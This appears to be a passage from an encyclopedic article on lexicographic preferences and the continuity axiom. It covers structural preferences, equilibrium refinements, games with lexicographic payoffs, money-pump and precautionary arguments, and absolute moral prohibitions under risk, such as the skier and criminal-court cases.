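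Siniscalchi represents such beliefs with sequences of ordinary probability measures. The measures in each sequence give positive probability to every event the manufacturer might learn has happened, and their conditional probabilities approach the manufacturer's beliefs as the sequence continues. The manufacturer prefers one act to another only if, in every such sequence, the first act has the higher expected utility from some point on.

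For example, the probabilities at step k might be 1/(k + 1) for batteries and 1/(k + 1)² for fuel cells, or the reverse. A prize of $100 if batteries work is eventually better than $1 if fuel cells work in the first sequence but worse in the second, so the manufacturer prefers neither. It is not indifferent between them, because it prefers $200 if batteries work to $100 if batteries work, yet cannot compare either with $1 if fuel cells work.

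Continuity also fails. The manufacturer prefers $1 for certain to $2 if batteries work, and prefers $2 if batteries work to $1 if batteries work. If the best and worst of these options are mixed with any positive weight a on the certain dollar, the mixture's expected value approaches a, while the middle bet's approaches 0, so no such mixture is worse than the middle bet.

Siniscalchi calls an event implausible if no prize paid when it happens, however large, would persuade a person to accept a worse result when it does not. His axioms keep independence but require completeness and continuity only for sure outcomes and for what remains of each event after removing its implausible parts. These axioms determine the person's utilities and conditional beliefs. He proves that, among preferences that satisfy the axioms and share those utilities and beliefs, structural preferences make the fewest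 strict comparisons and so depart as little as possible from expected utility. Adding one more continuity axiom leaves only structural preferences.

Structural preferences are not lexicographic, even when the person has beliefs given every event. Suppose a and b are equally likely, c is implausible, and she has no definite view about tiny differences between a and b. She cannot compare a bet that wins 1 on a and loses 1 on b with its reverse, or with a free prize of 1 on c. A ranked list of probabilities treats the bet and its reverse alike only if it gives a and b equal probabilities at every level, which makes the bet worth 0 at every level. But the prize on c has a positive value at some level, so someone with that list would prefer the prize to the bet.

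Siniscalchi's method needs only the person's preferences before anything happens, whereas Myerson's needs preferences given each event. Siniscalchi objects that when two events cannot both occur, nobody can observe the person's choices given each of them. But the preferences in his own model are incomplete, and an experimenter who forces a choice between unranked options may record a preference the person does not have.

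### Choosing among equilibria

In a game, each player chooses an action, and the payoffs depend on what everyone chooses. A player using a mixed strategy chooses an action at random with stated probabilities. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if none of them can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

Some games have several equilibria, not all of them plausible. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives an example in which two players have the same payoffs and each has three actions, here named low, middle and high.

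| Own action | Other plays low | Other plays middle | Other plays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players choose low, both choose middle, or both choose high. Middle weakly dominates low. Reinhard Selten excluded equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must remain a best reply under some pattern of mistakes in which every unintended action has a positive probability that shrinks to zero. Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires players to make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones.

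Blume and colleagues describe both ideas in terms of beliefs, without assuming that players make mistakes. Each player has a lexicographic probability system over the other's actions. The first measure matches the strategy the other player uses, and gives positive probability only to actions that are best for the other player given that player's own beliefs. These conditions alone give exactly the Nash equilibria.

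In a two-player game, an equilibrium is perfect if and only if some ranked beliefs support it and give every action positive probability at some level. It is proper if and only if some such beliefs also make one action infinitely more likely than another whenever the other player prefers the first to the second.

- **Both low.** A player who is certain that the other will choose low gets 1 from low or middle. Some later measure must give middle or high a positive probability, and middle is then better. The equilibrium is not perfect.
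- **Both middle.** Middle and high both pay 2 if the other player chooses middle. If low is the next most likely action, middle pays 1 and high pays 0, so middle is best and the equilibrium is perfect. But each player prefers high to low, because they pay 2 and 1 against middle. If beliefs respect this preference, high is more likely than low, and it is then better to choose high. The equilibrium is not proper.
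- **Both high.** Against high, the actions pay 3, 2 and 1, so each player can rank the other's actions as high, middle and low. These beliefs respect preferences, and the equilibrium is proper.

The method works because ranked beliefs and vanishing mistakes are interchangeable in finite games. With two measures, p₁ and p₂, one can form the ordinary measure (1 - r)p₁ + rp₂ and let r shrink to zero. When r is small enough, this measure ranks any given finite set of acts exactly as the lexicographic system does. Conversely, any sequence of measures on finitely many states contains a subsequence of this form, perhaps with more levels.

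The measures sometimes have to overlap. In another of their examples, the only equilibrium has player 2 mixing evenly between two actions and never choosing a third. If player 1's second measure gave probability only to the third action, player 1 would strictly prefer one action and no longer mix. The equilibrium holds only if the second measure also gives probability to one of the actions that player 2 uses.

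With more than two players, perfect and proper equilibrium also require that any two players have the same beliefs about any third player, and that each player considers the others' choices independent. This independence must be strong, meaning that an equivalent measure with infinitesimals is an exact product of one measure for each player. Myerson found an example in which learning one player's choice never changes a person's preferences about another's, but no such product exists. Blume and colleagues are not fully convinced that players should satisfy the strong form.

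### Games with lexicographic payoffs

Those games have ordinary payoffs, and only the beliefs are ranked. If the payoffs are lexicographic, there may be no equilibrium. In 1954, Robert Thrall wrote about Hausner's theory and concluded that such utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and later authors repeated this. Fishburn admitted that Thrall had convinced him too, before he found the counterexamples presented in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1971).

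His main example is a game with two players and two actions each, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game could describe an inspector who visits either a harbour or an airfield and a smuggler who uses one of them. The inspector gains at level 1 from a catch at the harbour but only at level 2 from a catch at the airfield.

| Inspector's choice | Smuggler at harbour | Smuggler at airfield |
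|---|---|---|
| Harbour | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Airfield | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the inspector visits the harbour with probability a and the smuggler uses it with probability p, the inspector's expected utilities are

(ap, (1 - a)(1 - p)).

If p is positive, the inspector can gain at level 1 only at the harbour, so she must go there for certain. The smuggler then does best to avoid the harbour, so p must be 0. But if p is 0, the inspector must go to the airfield for certain, and the smuggler then does best to use the harbour. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

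The inspector does not even have a maximin strategy, which is one whose worst possible result is as good as possible. If a is positive, the smuggler's most damaging reply is to use the airfield, which gives her (0, 1 - a). She therefore wants a to be as small as possible. But if a is 0, the smuggler uses the harbour and she gets (0, 0), which is worse than her result for any a strictly between 0 and 1. The smuggler, by contrast, can minimise the inspector's best result by always using the airfield.

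The usual proof that an equilibrium exists applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the players' best replies. Every strategy of one player must have at least one best reply, and any mixture of best replies must also be a best reply. Both conditions hold here because each level is linear in the probabilities. The theorem also requires that if a sequence of strategies approaches a limit, and best replies to them approach a limit too, the second limit is a best reply to the first. This condition needs continuity, and it fails here because the inspector's best reply is the harbour as p approaches 0 but the airfield when p reaches 0.

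The proof that each player has a maximin or minimax strategy fails for a similar reason. With ordinary utilities, the worst result varies continuously with a, so it reaches a maximum. Here it improves as a approaches 0 but drops at 0. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) identifies the same pattern, an improving sequence with a worse limit, as essential to a failure of equilibrium in games with infinitely many moves. This failure can occur even with one player, as when an agent always gains by waiting one step longer.

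Fishburn also shows that safe strategies for both players do not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose a catch at either place counts equally at level 1, and at level 2 the inspector prefers to be at the harbour while the smuggler prefers her not to be there. Her utilities are then (ap + (1 - a)(1 - p), a). Each player's safe strategy is to toss a fair coin. But if the smuggler tosses a coin, the inspector's choices tie at level 1, and she goes to the harbour because she prefers it at level 2. The smuggler then switches to the airfield to avoid her.

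*Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) proves that every equilibrium of a lexicographic game is also an equilibrium of the game with only the first level. If the first level has just one equilibrium, the whole game has that equilibrium or none. The actions a player mixes in equilibrium must tie at every level, and a tie at level 1 gives no reason to expect one at level 2. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (2021) gives a game in which the only level 1 equilibrium has both players mixing evenly. This mixture fails at level 2, so the game has no equilibrium. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) also finds a game with no equilibrium, in which agents put the probability of reaching a goal before everything else.

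Fishburn's conclusion that game theory without continuity is "rather barren" is too pessimistic for games in which the level 1 equilibrium gives each player a single best action, because the lower levels then never matter. But the lack of continuity is a serious problem in games of hiding and searching, where any predictable choice loses.

One response is to change the definition of equilibrium. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) proposes a "lexicographic Nash equilibrium" that reduces to the usual Nash equilibrium when payoffs are real numbers. It is not the concept Blume and colleagues introduced in 1991, despite the name.

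Another response is to allow infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose first that a catch at the airfield is worth an ordinary number w, compared with 1 at the harbour. At equilibrium, each player chooses the harbour with probability

w/(1 + w).

If w is 0.01, the formula gives the harbour a probability of about 1 per cent. As w approaches 0, the equilibrium approaches one in which both players always choose the airfield, which is not an equilibrium of the lexicographic game. But if w is a positive infinitesimal ε, the formula still applies and gives the harbour an infinitesimal probability.

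Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2021), in *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games*, develop an algorithm that solves such games by linear programming with infinite and infinitesimal numbers. They test it on rock-paper-scissors with an infinitesimal bonus η for one player when her paper beats the other's rock. This game has no equilibrium in real probabilities, because the only candidate is to play each action a third of the time, which requires her actions to have equal expected payoffs, and the bonus makes them unequal. With infinitesimal probabilities, the game has an equilibrium in which she plays rock with probability 1/3, paper with about 1/3 - η/9 and scissors with about 1/3 + η/9.

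No coin or die can give an action an infinitesimal probability. We could instead treat these probabilities as each player's beliefs about the other, so that nobody has to randomise. The smuggler would then believe that the inspector will visit the airfield, and consider a visit to the harbour infinitely less likely. To find the two sites equally risky, he has to balance an infinitely unlikely catch at the harbour against an infinitely less important one at the airfield. That balance depends on the exact size of ε, which his choices between ordinary lotteries do not determine.

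## Whether rationality requires continuity

Most people accept slightly higher risks of death for small conveniences. They cross a busy road to reach a better café, or drive to a shop when they could stay at home. This behaviour is consistent with continuity but not with a strict priority on survival. According to *The Archimedean axiom*, a 2011 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, continuity could fail because of extreme fear or an extreme attachment to a symbol or to a principle against such trade-offs.

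A strict priority can also lead a person to give up everything else she values. Suppose the cautious person faces a 0.001 risk of disaster and will otherwise get the good outcome. A seller repeatedly offers to halve the risk for a fee that lowers the level 2 utility of every safe outcome by 1, and she accepts each time. After ten purchases her risk is just under one in a million, and the good outcome is worth no more to her than the poor one was at the start. An expected utility maximiser who gives disaster a penalty of 5,990 buys twice and stops, because the third purchase would be worth only about 0.75 to her, less than the fee.

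People's habits show that they do not give their own survival strict priority, but this leaves open whether someone could reasonably do so, and whether any outcome is bad enough that avoiding it deserves such priority. Human extinction is a more plausible candidate. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) discusses the 2008 test run of the Large Hadron Collider. Before the test, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that the particle accelerator might create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed attempts to stop the test. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, concluded that there was no danger because such collisions had already happened many times in nature.

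Stefánsson agrees that CERN's experiment was justified but doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain of its safety. If the critics' arguments raised the probability of extinction at all, a strict priority on avoiding extinction would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits.

This assumes that abandoning the physics carried the lower total risk. The physics might have helped people avert a later catastrophe, in which case abandoning it was the riskier choice. But that hardly makes the rule more attractive, because the decision would then depend on which of two tiny, speculative probabilities was larger. Stefánsson also assumes that extinction is only finitely bad. Someone who thinks it is infinitely worse than any loss of knowledge will care about even a tiny difference in its probability.

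### Is the axiom only a convenience?

Blume and colleagues credit Richter with the suspicion that economists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. The axiom requires only that a suitable probability exist, however small, so no finite list of choices can violate it. A person who refuses a gamble at a risk of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion might still accept it at one in a trillion. Any finite set of lexicographic choices could also result from some finite penalty. By contrast, three choices are enough to reveal a cycle in a person's preferences.

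The continuity axiom does look like a convenience, since no set of observations could contradict it. But this also weakens the case for a strict priority, because if some finite penalty would explain every choice the cautious person will ever make, she has little practical reason to insist that her penalty is infinite.

Her preferences also seem consistent. Refusing a gamble at one level of risk does not conflict with refusing it at another, and she can say in advance what she would do in every case. A critic would need some further principle to show that her priorities are irrational and not just extreme.

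Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel defend lexicographic utility on practical grounds. They use it to make the precautionary principle precise. Under the version of this principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not postpone cost-effective environmental protection merely because the science is uncertain. According to Stefánsson, they argue that probabilities and utilities are sometimes too indefinite for an expected utility calculation, and that a strict priority may then be a good enough approximation and lead to better decisions. One could accept this defence and still believe that a small enough risk of catastrophe would be worth taking.

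### Catastrophes that come in degrees

Another argument for continuity starts from cases in which almost everyone accepts it. Suppose the outcomes x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ run from best to worst in small steps. At any outcome between the two ends, a person would accept some small chance of dropping one step if she would otherwise rise one step. If her preferences satisfy independence, each step down is then at most some finite multiple of the step above it.

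The whole drop is therefore also finite. Suppose there are eleven steps and none is more than twice as large as the one before. If the first step counts as 1, the whole drop is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,047. She then prefers x₀ with a risk of x₁₁ to a sure x₁ whenever the risk is below 1/2,047, even if x₁₁ is a catastrophe.

Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that continuity in such easy cases leads to continuity in extreme ones. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) found a flaw in his argument and gave a better proof, though they think it is harder to say what the result implies. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion using transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs. His argument concerns people who maximise a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when outcomes are certain.

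The cautious person can reply that the step from poor to disaster is not small. She accepts no chance of disaster in return for rising from poor to modest, so the argument fails at that step. A strict priority therefore requires a break between two neighbouring outcomes. Such a break is more plausible for extinction, which either happens or does not, than for a catastrophe that is a matter of degree.

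Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. It has decided that x patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x - 1, and the government judges that the economic gain from avoiding a lockdown justifies that many. Then an expert whom nobody much trusts predicts x patients. If the government gives his forecast any positive probability, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the two forecasts differ by only one patient.

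The number might matter because hospitals can treat only x - 1 patients. But if x patients need treatment, only one misses it, and the average chance of being that patient is 1/x. The government could remove the threshold by putting the expected number of deaths at level 1, but it would then have to give up any economic gain, however large, if doing so reduced the expected number of deaths at all. Steel and Bartha suggest that each death might count as a catastrophe in some settings. Stefánsson objects that a single death is not a catastrophe from a whole society's point of view.

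### Money pumps

Some philosophers argue that irrational preferences expose a person to exploitation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige for only a little less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges he has his original offer and $60 less.

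A lexicographic expected utility maximiser has transitive preferences, so any series of trades that she prefers at each step leaves her with something she prefers to what she had at the start. This holds even when chance events come between the trades, because her preferences also satisfy independence, and so her ranking of two options does not change when she learns that the other possibilities have not occurred.

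Dominance arguments also fail to show that an agent with lexicographic preferences is irrational. Suppose one option gives her something better than another if a coin lands on heads, and something at least as good if it lands on tails. We can turn the dominated option into the dominating one by changing the result on heads and then the result on tails. By independence, the first change is an improvement for her and the second does no harm, so she chooses the dominating option.

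Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument". It assumes that a person who prefers one option to another would still prefer it after paying some small amount for it. The cautious person meets this condition. She prefers good to modest even after paying 5 for good, since the list (0, 5) beats (0, 4). She also prefers modest to good with any risk e of disaster, so by transitivity she will pay 5 to exchange good with risk e for good without risk, however small e is. With a penalty of 5,990, an expected utility maximiser would pay at most 6,000e, or 0.006 when e is one in a million.

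As e approaches 0, the cautious person comes arbitrarily close to paying 5 for something she would have had anyway. Gustafsson proposes that rationality forbids this as well as sure losses. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than one that forbids only sure losses, but still finds it compelling.

The two principles differ in an important way, though, because nothing that could happen would make the professor's payments worthwhile, whereas the cautious person's payment saves her from disaster with probability e. People buy insurance for the same kind of reason. The cautious person pays far more for this protection than most people would, but whether she pays too much depends on how bad the disaster is, which is in dispute.

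Gustafsson makes a parallel argument against someone who would pay a fixed amount for any chance, however small, of an infinitely better outcome. He considers the reply that the payment is reasonable if the outcome really is infinitely better. He answers that this person should then be willing to pay any finite amount, which seems fanatical. But anyone who gives the better outcome strict priority already accepts that consequence, so the charge of fanaticism does not show that their preferences are inconsistent.

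Endless series of offers seem to threaten people who satisfy continuity as well as those with lexicographic preferences. In another of Gustafsson's examples, an exploiter offers a little more money at every trade but takes it all back, plus an extra charge, from anyone who never stops. This seems to trap everyone who prefers more money to less. Gustafsson argues that they can escape with foresight, because someone who expected to accept every later offer would refuse the first.

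### How often options tie

A more practical objection is that the lower levels almost never matter. If the risk of disaster varies continuously, two options chosen without regard to it will hardly ever carry the same risk. Any difference, even one in the thirtieth decimal place, overrides everything at level 2. Thinking about level 2 also takes time that a person could spend estimating the risks more accurately. So it might seem sensible to ignore the lower levels altogether.

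One reply is that many options carry no risk of disaster, since a choice between two pairs of socks, for example, seems to have nothing to do with human extinction. But someone who slightly doubts all her assumptions will rarely give such a risk a probability of exactly zero, and the two pairs might affect the risk differently through some remote chain of events.

She can still judge the two risks equal, because these probabilities are her own degrees of belief and she may have no more reason to fear the green socks than the red. Exact ties are then common in everyday choices, but they are fragile, and fewer remain as she learns more. If she hears a rumour that the dye in the green socks comes from a slightly more dangerous factory, the tie is broken and she must choose the red socks, however much she prefers green.

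Another reply is that people judge risks only in coarse categories. Suppose a woman puts risks below 0.01 in the lowest category, risks from 0.01 to just below 0.02 in the next, and so on. She compares options by risk category first, and by level 2 value only when they fall in the same category. Many options will tie on risk, and her ranking is complete and transitive. But like a chance constraint, her ranking violates independence, and this exposes her to a real money pump of a kind that Gustafsson describes.

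Let G be a gamble with probability 0.985 of good and 0.015 of disaster. She prefers modest to G, because G's risk is in the second category. She holds a ticket that gives her G if a coin lands on heads and modest if it lands on tails. The ticket's total risk is 0.0075, which is in the lowest category, and its level 2 value is about 6.9, so she prefers the ticket to a sure modest outcome.

She knows that if the coin lands on heads, someone will offer her modest in exchange for G, and she will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore means getting modest for certain, which is worth 4. If she can prevent the later offer by paying a fee of 1 now, the ticket is still worth about 5.9, so she pays. She could have had the same ticket without paying the fee by refusing the later offer. The cautious person avoids this trap because she never prefers the ticket to modest.

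### The cost of ignoring small differences

A person might ignore any difference in risk below some tolerance, instead of using fixed categories. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and she has three options.

| Option | Risk of disaster | Level 2 value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.008 | 5 |
| C | 0.016 | 10 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, because only A and C differ in risk by more than the tolerance. Her preferences form a cycle, as they did with the tolerance of one in a million, so each option is worse than one of the others.

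The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this form in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders. In a semiorder, one option ranks above another only if it is better by more than some threshold, so A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A ranks above C. A lexicographic semiorder applies such a threshold to the most important feature and uses the next feature when the difference doesn't exceed the threshold. The academic who bribes the dean seems to follow a rule like this, since he ignores a $500 difference in salary but not a $1,000 difference.

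Foresight does not protect someone with such a cycle. Suppose the woman with the tolerance has option C and knows she will receive up to three offers. First, she can pay 1 to keep C and end the offers. If she refuses, she can exchange C for B, which also ends them. If she refuses that too, she can exchange C for A.

She would accept the last offer, because she prefers A to C. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between B and A, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and C with the fee, which has a risk of 0.016 and a value of about 9. She prefers C with the fee and pays for it, although she could have kept C for free by refusing all three offers. This is a version of Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump.

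A tolerance for an option's total risk, like the one in Roumasset's rule for farmers, avoids the cycle. It treats a risk below a set limit as small enough to ignore, or what lawyers call "de minimis". But an exact limit brings back the sensitivity to trivial differences that the tolerance was supposed to remove. In the collider case, Stefánsson imagines that one more dissenting scientist raises the estimated probability from just below the limit to just above it. CERN would then have to abandon an experiment it could have run the day before.

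He also considers a vague limit, with no exact point at which a risk becomes too large to ignore. God might offer a government higher national income in return for a tiny risk of human extinction, then a little more income for a little more risk, and so on. No single increase seems large enough to turn a negligible risk into a serious one, so the government prefers each offer to the one before. Eventually the risk is clearly serious and the government prefers the first offer to the last, so its preferences form a cycle.

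The government might say that for some neighbouring offers there is no fact about which is better. If it may then choose either, its rule still permits the cycle, and if it may choose neither, it has no permissible choice when those are its only options. Stefánsson concludes that lexicographic versions of the precautionary principle lead to extreme sensitivity, cycles or paralysis. A strict priority without tolerance leads only to extreme sensitivity. He grants that his examples assume unrealistically exact predictions, and that the rule may still do better in practice than an expected utility calculation with unreliable inputs.

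### Experiments

An experiment can refute a strict priority more easily than it can confirm one. If a person accepts a higher known risk of some outcome even once, in exchange for a gain in something less important, avoiding that outcome does not have strict priority for her. If she refuses, the experimenter learns only that any finite penalty she places on that outcome must be large.

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, tested a related axiom, monotone continuity. Roughly, it requires that a sufficiently unlikely change in outcomes never reverse a strict preference. They asked 50 graduate and doctoral students to imagine that kidnappers had locked them in a room with nothing interesting to do and no chance of escape. Each student received €15 regardless of their answers.

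The students first compared two lotteries. One gave 3 months of captivity with probability 0.33 and 2 months otherwise. The other gave x₁ months with probability 0.33 and 1 month otherwise. Each student named the x₁ that made the two equally bad. The researchers then replaced the 3 months with x₁ and asked for a new value x₂, and so on up to x₆. Under expected utility, each increase from one value to the next is equally bad. Someone who minded every month equally would name about 5 months for x₁ and about 15 for x₆.

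Next, the students considered a lottery between x₆ and 3 months, and gave the probability of x₆ that would make the lottery as bad as one of the intermediate periods for certain. Expected utility predicts a probability of 1/6 for x₁, 2/6 for x₂ and so on. The researchers then replaced x₆ with 40 years and asked for the probability again. Chanel and Chichilnisky report that all the behaviour agreed with expected utility before the catastrophic 40-year period was introduced, but that 52 per cent of the students departed from it afterwards.

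The result suggests that fear changes how people treat small risks, but it is weak evidence against the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A student who names a positive probability at which the lottery ties with a shorter captivity has given the tie that the axiom requires, which the cautious person could not do. The students also faced no real consequences, and the prediction for 40 years depends on how one extends a student's utility function beyond x₆, which may be little more than a year.

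*Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) reports that expected utility performs well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40 per cent of subjects. The paper tests independence rather than continuity. The pattern is a better fit for people who give certainty itself a special value than for the cautious person, whose preferences jump at every level of risk.

Some lexicographic rules do treat certainty differently. Blume and colleagues describe one by Itzhak Gilboa that first compares the worst possible outcomes of two gambles, then uses a combination of the worst outcome and expected utility. It can explain the choices many people make in Allais's gambles. They prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million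 to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Gilboa's rule favours the sure million because its worst outcome is better. Both gambles in the second pair could pay nothing, so the choice between them can depend on expected utility. Gilboa modifies independence as well as continuity, so these choices do not support the cautious person's preferences, which satisfy independence.

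## Absolute moral prohibitions under risk

Some moral theories give certain duties strict priority over everything else. Immanuel Kant held that people must keep their promises however much good they could do by breaking them, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Philosophers call such theories absolutist. They belong to deontology, the family of theories that say an act can be wrong even if it would have the best consequences.

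An absolute prohibition settles cases in which a person knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind, but often she knows only that it might be. A football fan who spends the afternoon watching a game may be breaking a forgotten promise to help a friend, and a jury that convicts a defendant may be punishing an innocent person. A theory with absolute prohibitions needs a further rule for such acts.

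Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, rejects three such rules. Zero tolerance is the probability-one constraint again, which forbids nearly every act. Full tolerance forbids only acts that are certain to be violations, so it hardly ever applies. A risk limit is a chance constraint, and large enough benefits can justify any risk below the limit.

Some absolutists try to make zero tolerance workable by forbidding only intentional harm to the innocent. A pilot can't be certain that his bombs will miss civilians, but perhaps he can be certain that he doesn't intend to hit them. Huemer replies that people sometimes intentionally harm someone who is only probably guilty, as courts do when they punish. The absolutist still has to decide how probable guilt must be before punishment is permissible.

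### Two skiers and a criminal court

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published the best-known objection to risk limits in 2006. Tarsney gives this version of their case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots him first. A woman with a rifle believes that she ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims but must never kill a person who endangers others innocently. She does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

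Suppose her limit is 0.05, and each skier has a probability of 0.03 of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is within the limit, so she ought to shoot the first skier and she ought to shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 - 0.97² = 0.0591, so she must not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that she may be a good enough shot to kill both with one bullet. Doing so seems to be a single act with a risk above the limit, yet it is hard to believe that using two bullets would be permissible and using one would not.

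Huemer prefers the example of criminal punishment, because many absolutists would allow killing a skier who is an innocent threat. If courts may punish only when guilt is certain, they can never punish anyone, but under any lower standard, even a very cautious one, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people. Suppose the highest permissible probability of punishing an innocent person is 0.05, and courts convict whenever the probability of innocence is no more than a thousandth of that, or 0.00005. If every conviction independently carries that much risk, the probability of at least one wrongful conviction passes 0.05 at the 1,026th conviction, and after a million it is practically one.

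Huemer's objection relies on a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts interact, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. Two convictions don't interact this way.

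Probability thresholds cause a corresponding problem for duties to promote something. Suppose a donor gives the creation of a masterpiece priority over any relief of mild poverty, but only when its probability is above 0.05. Two artists each have a 0.03 chance of producing one if she supports them. Under this rule, she should support neither if she considers them separately, but both if she considers them together.

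On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer later restated the objection with two defendants, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. A court that accepts up to a 5 per cent risk of punishing an innocent person may convict either defendant, but convicting both carries a 7.84 per cent chance of punishing at least one innocent person. He dismissed the reply that the convictions are acceptable if different juries decide them, because it would then be a grave injustice for one jury to try both defendants.

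A reader's comment on the post defends Anscombe's word "knowingly". A sensible person knows that some of her beliefs are false, but she does not knowingly believe anything false. A court may likewise know that some of its convictions are wrong without knowingly punishing an innocent person. This distinction defends the court system as a whole, but it does not settle how probable a particular defendant's innocence can be before punishing that defendant is prohibited.

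### Three rules and their problems

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, separates the critics' objections into three problems. Each arises under a different formal rule.

The Permissiveness Problem arises if violations have infinite disvalue. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 probability, respectively, of causing a fatal reaction. If a death has a value of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity. Earlier critics thought this would forbid every option. Lee-Stronach points out that maximising expected value permits all of them, because they tie for the best. Either way, the rule fails to select the safest drug.

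The lexicographic rule does select it, because -0.00000001 is the highest of the three level 1 values. But this rule leads to the Low Risk Problem, in which any difference in risk, however small, determines the choice. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official is considering a higher speed limit for self-driving cars. Level 1 is public safety and level 2 is passengers' pleasure.

| Option | If pedestrians are careless | If they are careful | Probability of carelessness | Expected values |
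|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | (-1,000, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.001 | (-1, 1) |
| Keep the limit | (-2, -1) | (0, -1) | 0.45 | (-0.9, -1) |

She has to keep the old limit, even though raising it would almost certainly make pedestrians careful. No increase in the passengers' pleasure could change this, and since exact ties are rare, their pleasure would hardly ever matter.

A risk limit allows small risks but leads to the Agglomeration Problem, as in the examples of the skiers and the courts. Two acts can each fall within the limit while their combined risk exceeds it, so the verdict depends on whether one judges them separately or together.

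One could always judge risky acts together and apply the limit to their combined risk. Huemer objects that the standard of proof would then depend on a juror's earlier verdicts. With a limit of 5 per cent, a new juror could convict on 95 per cent certainty of guilt, but a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need about 99 per cent. If one limit covered all juries together, the standard would rise with every conviction.

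Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* generalises the objection to limits. It considers theories on which an act's own prospects determine whether it is forbidden, whatever the alternatives. If such a theory permits some risks and forbids others that fall short of certainty, permissible acts can add up to a forbidden one. Such a theory also treats two forbidden acts alike when someone must choose between them, even if one is less wrongful and otherwise just as good. Lee-Stronach proves that the lexicographic rule avoids both problems.

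But his conditions require only that some risky acts be permissible, and the lexicographic rule meets them because it permits the safest option when every option carries risk. The rule still forbids the official to raise the speed limit. Jackson and Smith would also not call the rule absolutist, because they define an absolute prohibition as one that holds whatever the alternatives are. If every available act were certain to kill an innocent person, the lexicographic rule would still permit one of them.

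### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 by appealing to the separateness of persons, the idea that harms to different people do not add up to a larger harm that anyone suffers. Each skier faces a 0.03 risk of wrongful death, and nobody faces the combined risk of 0.0591. If the prohibition protects individuals, the limit should apply to the risk each one bears. On this view, the woman may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, and courts may convict a million defendants if the evidence against each is strong enough.

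The reply draws on many deontologists' belief that small benefits to many people cannot add up to a justification for gravely wronging one person. Those who believe this have some reason not to add up risks across people either. The Agglomeration Problem then returns only when several acts endanger the same person, as when two independent risks of 0.03 to one skier give him a total risk of 0.0591. Huemer, who examines a rule of this kind, accepts that such cases are rarer and less troubling.

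His main objection concerns a soldier in a just war who may impose a risk of at most 10 per cent on any innocent person. The soldier has three ways to end the war, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are all civilians and a 90 per cent chance that they are all soldiers.
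- He can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which will kill a million civilians.

The rule forbids the first option but allows the other two, because no civilian in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent. If the soldier could choose only between the brother and the cities, he would have to destroy a city.

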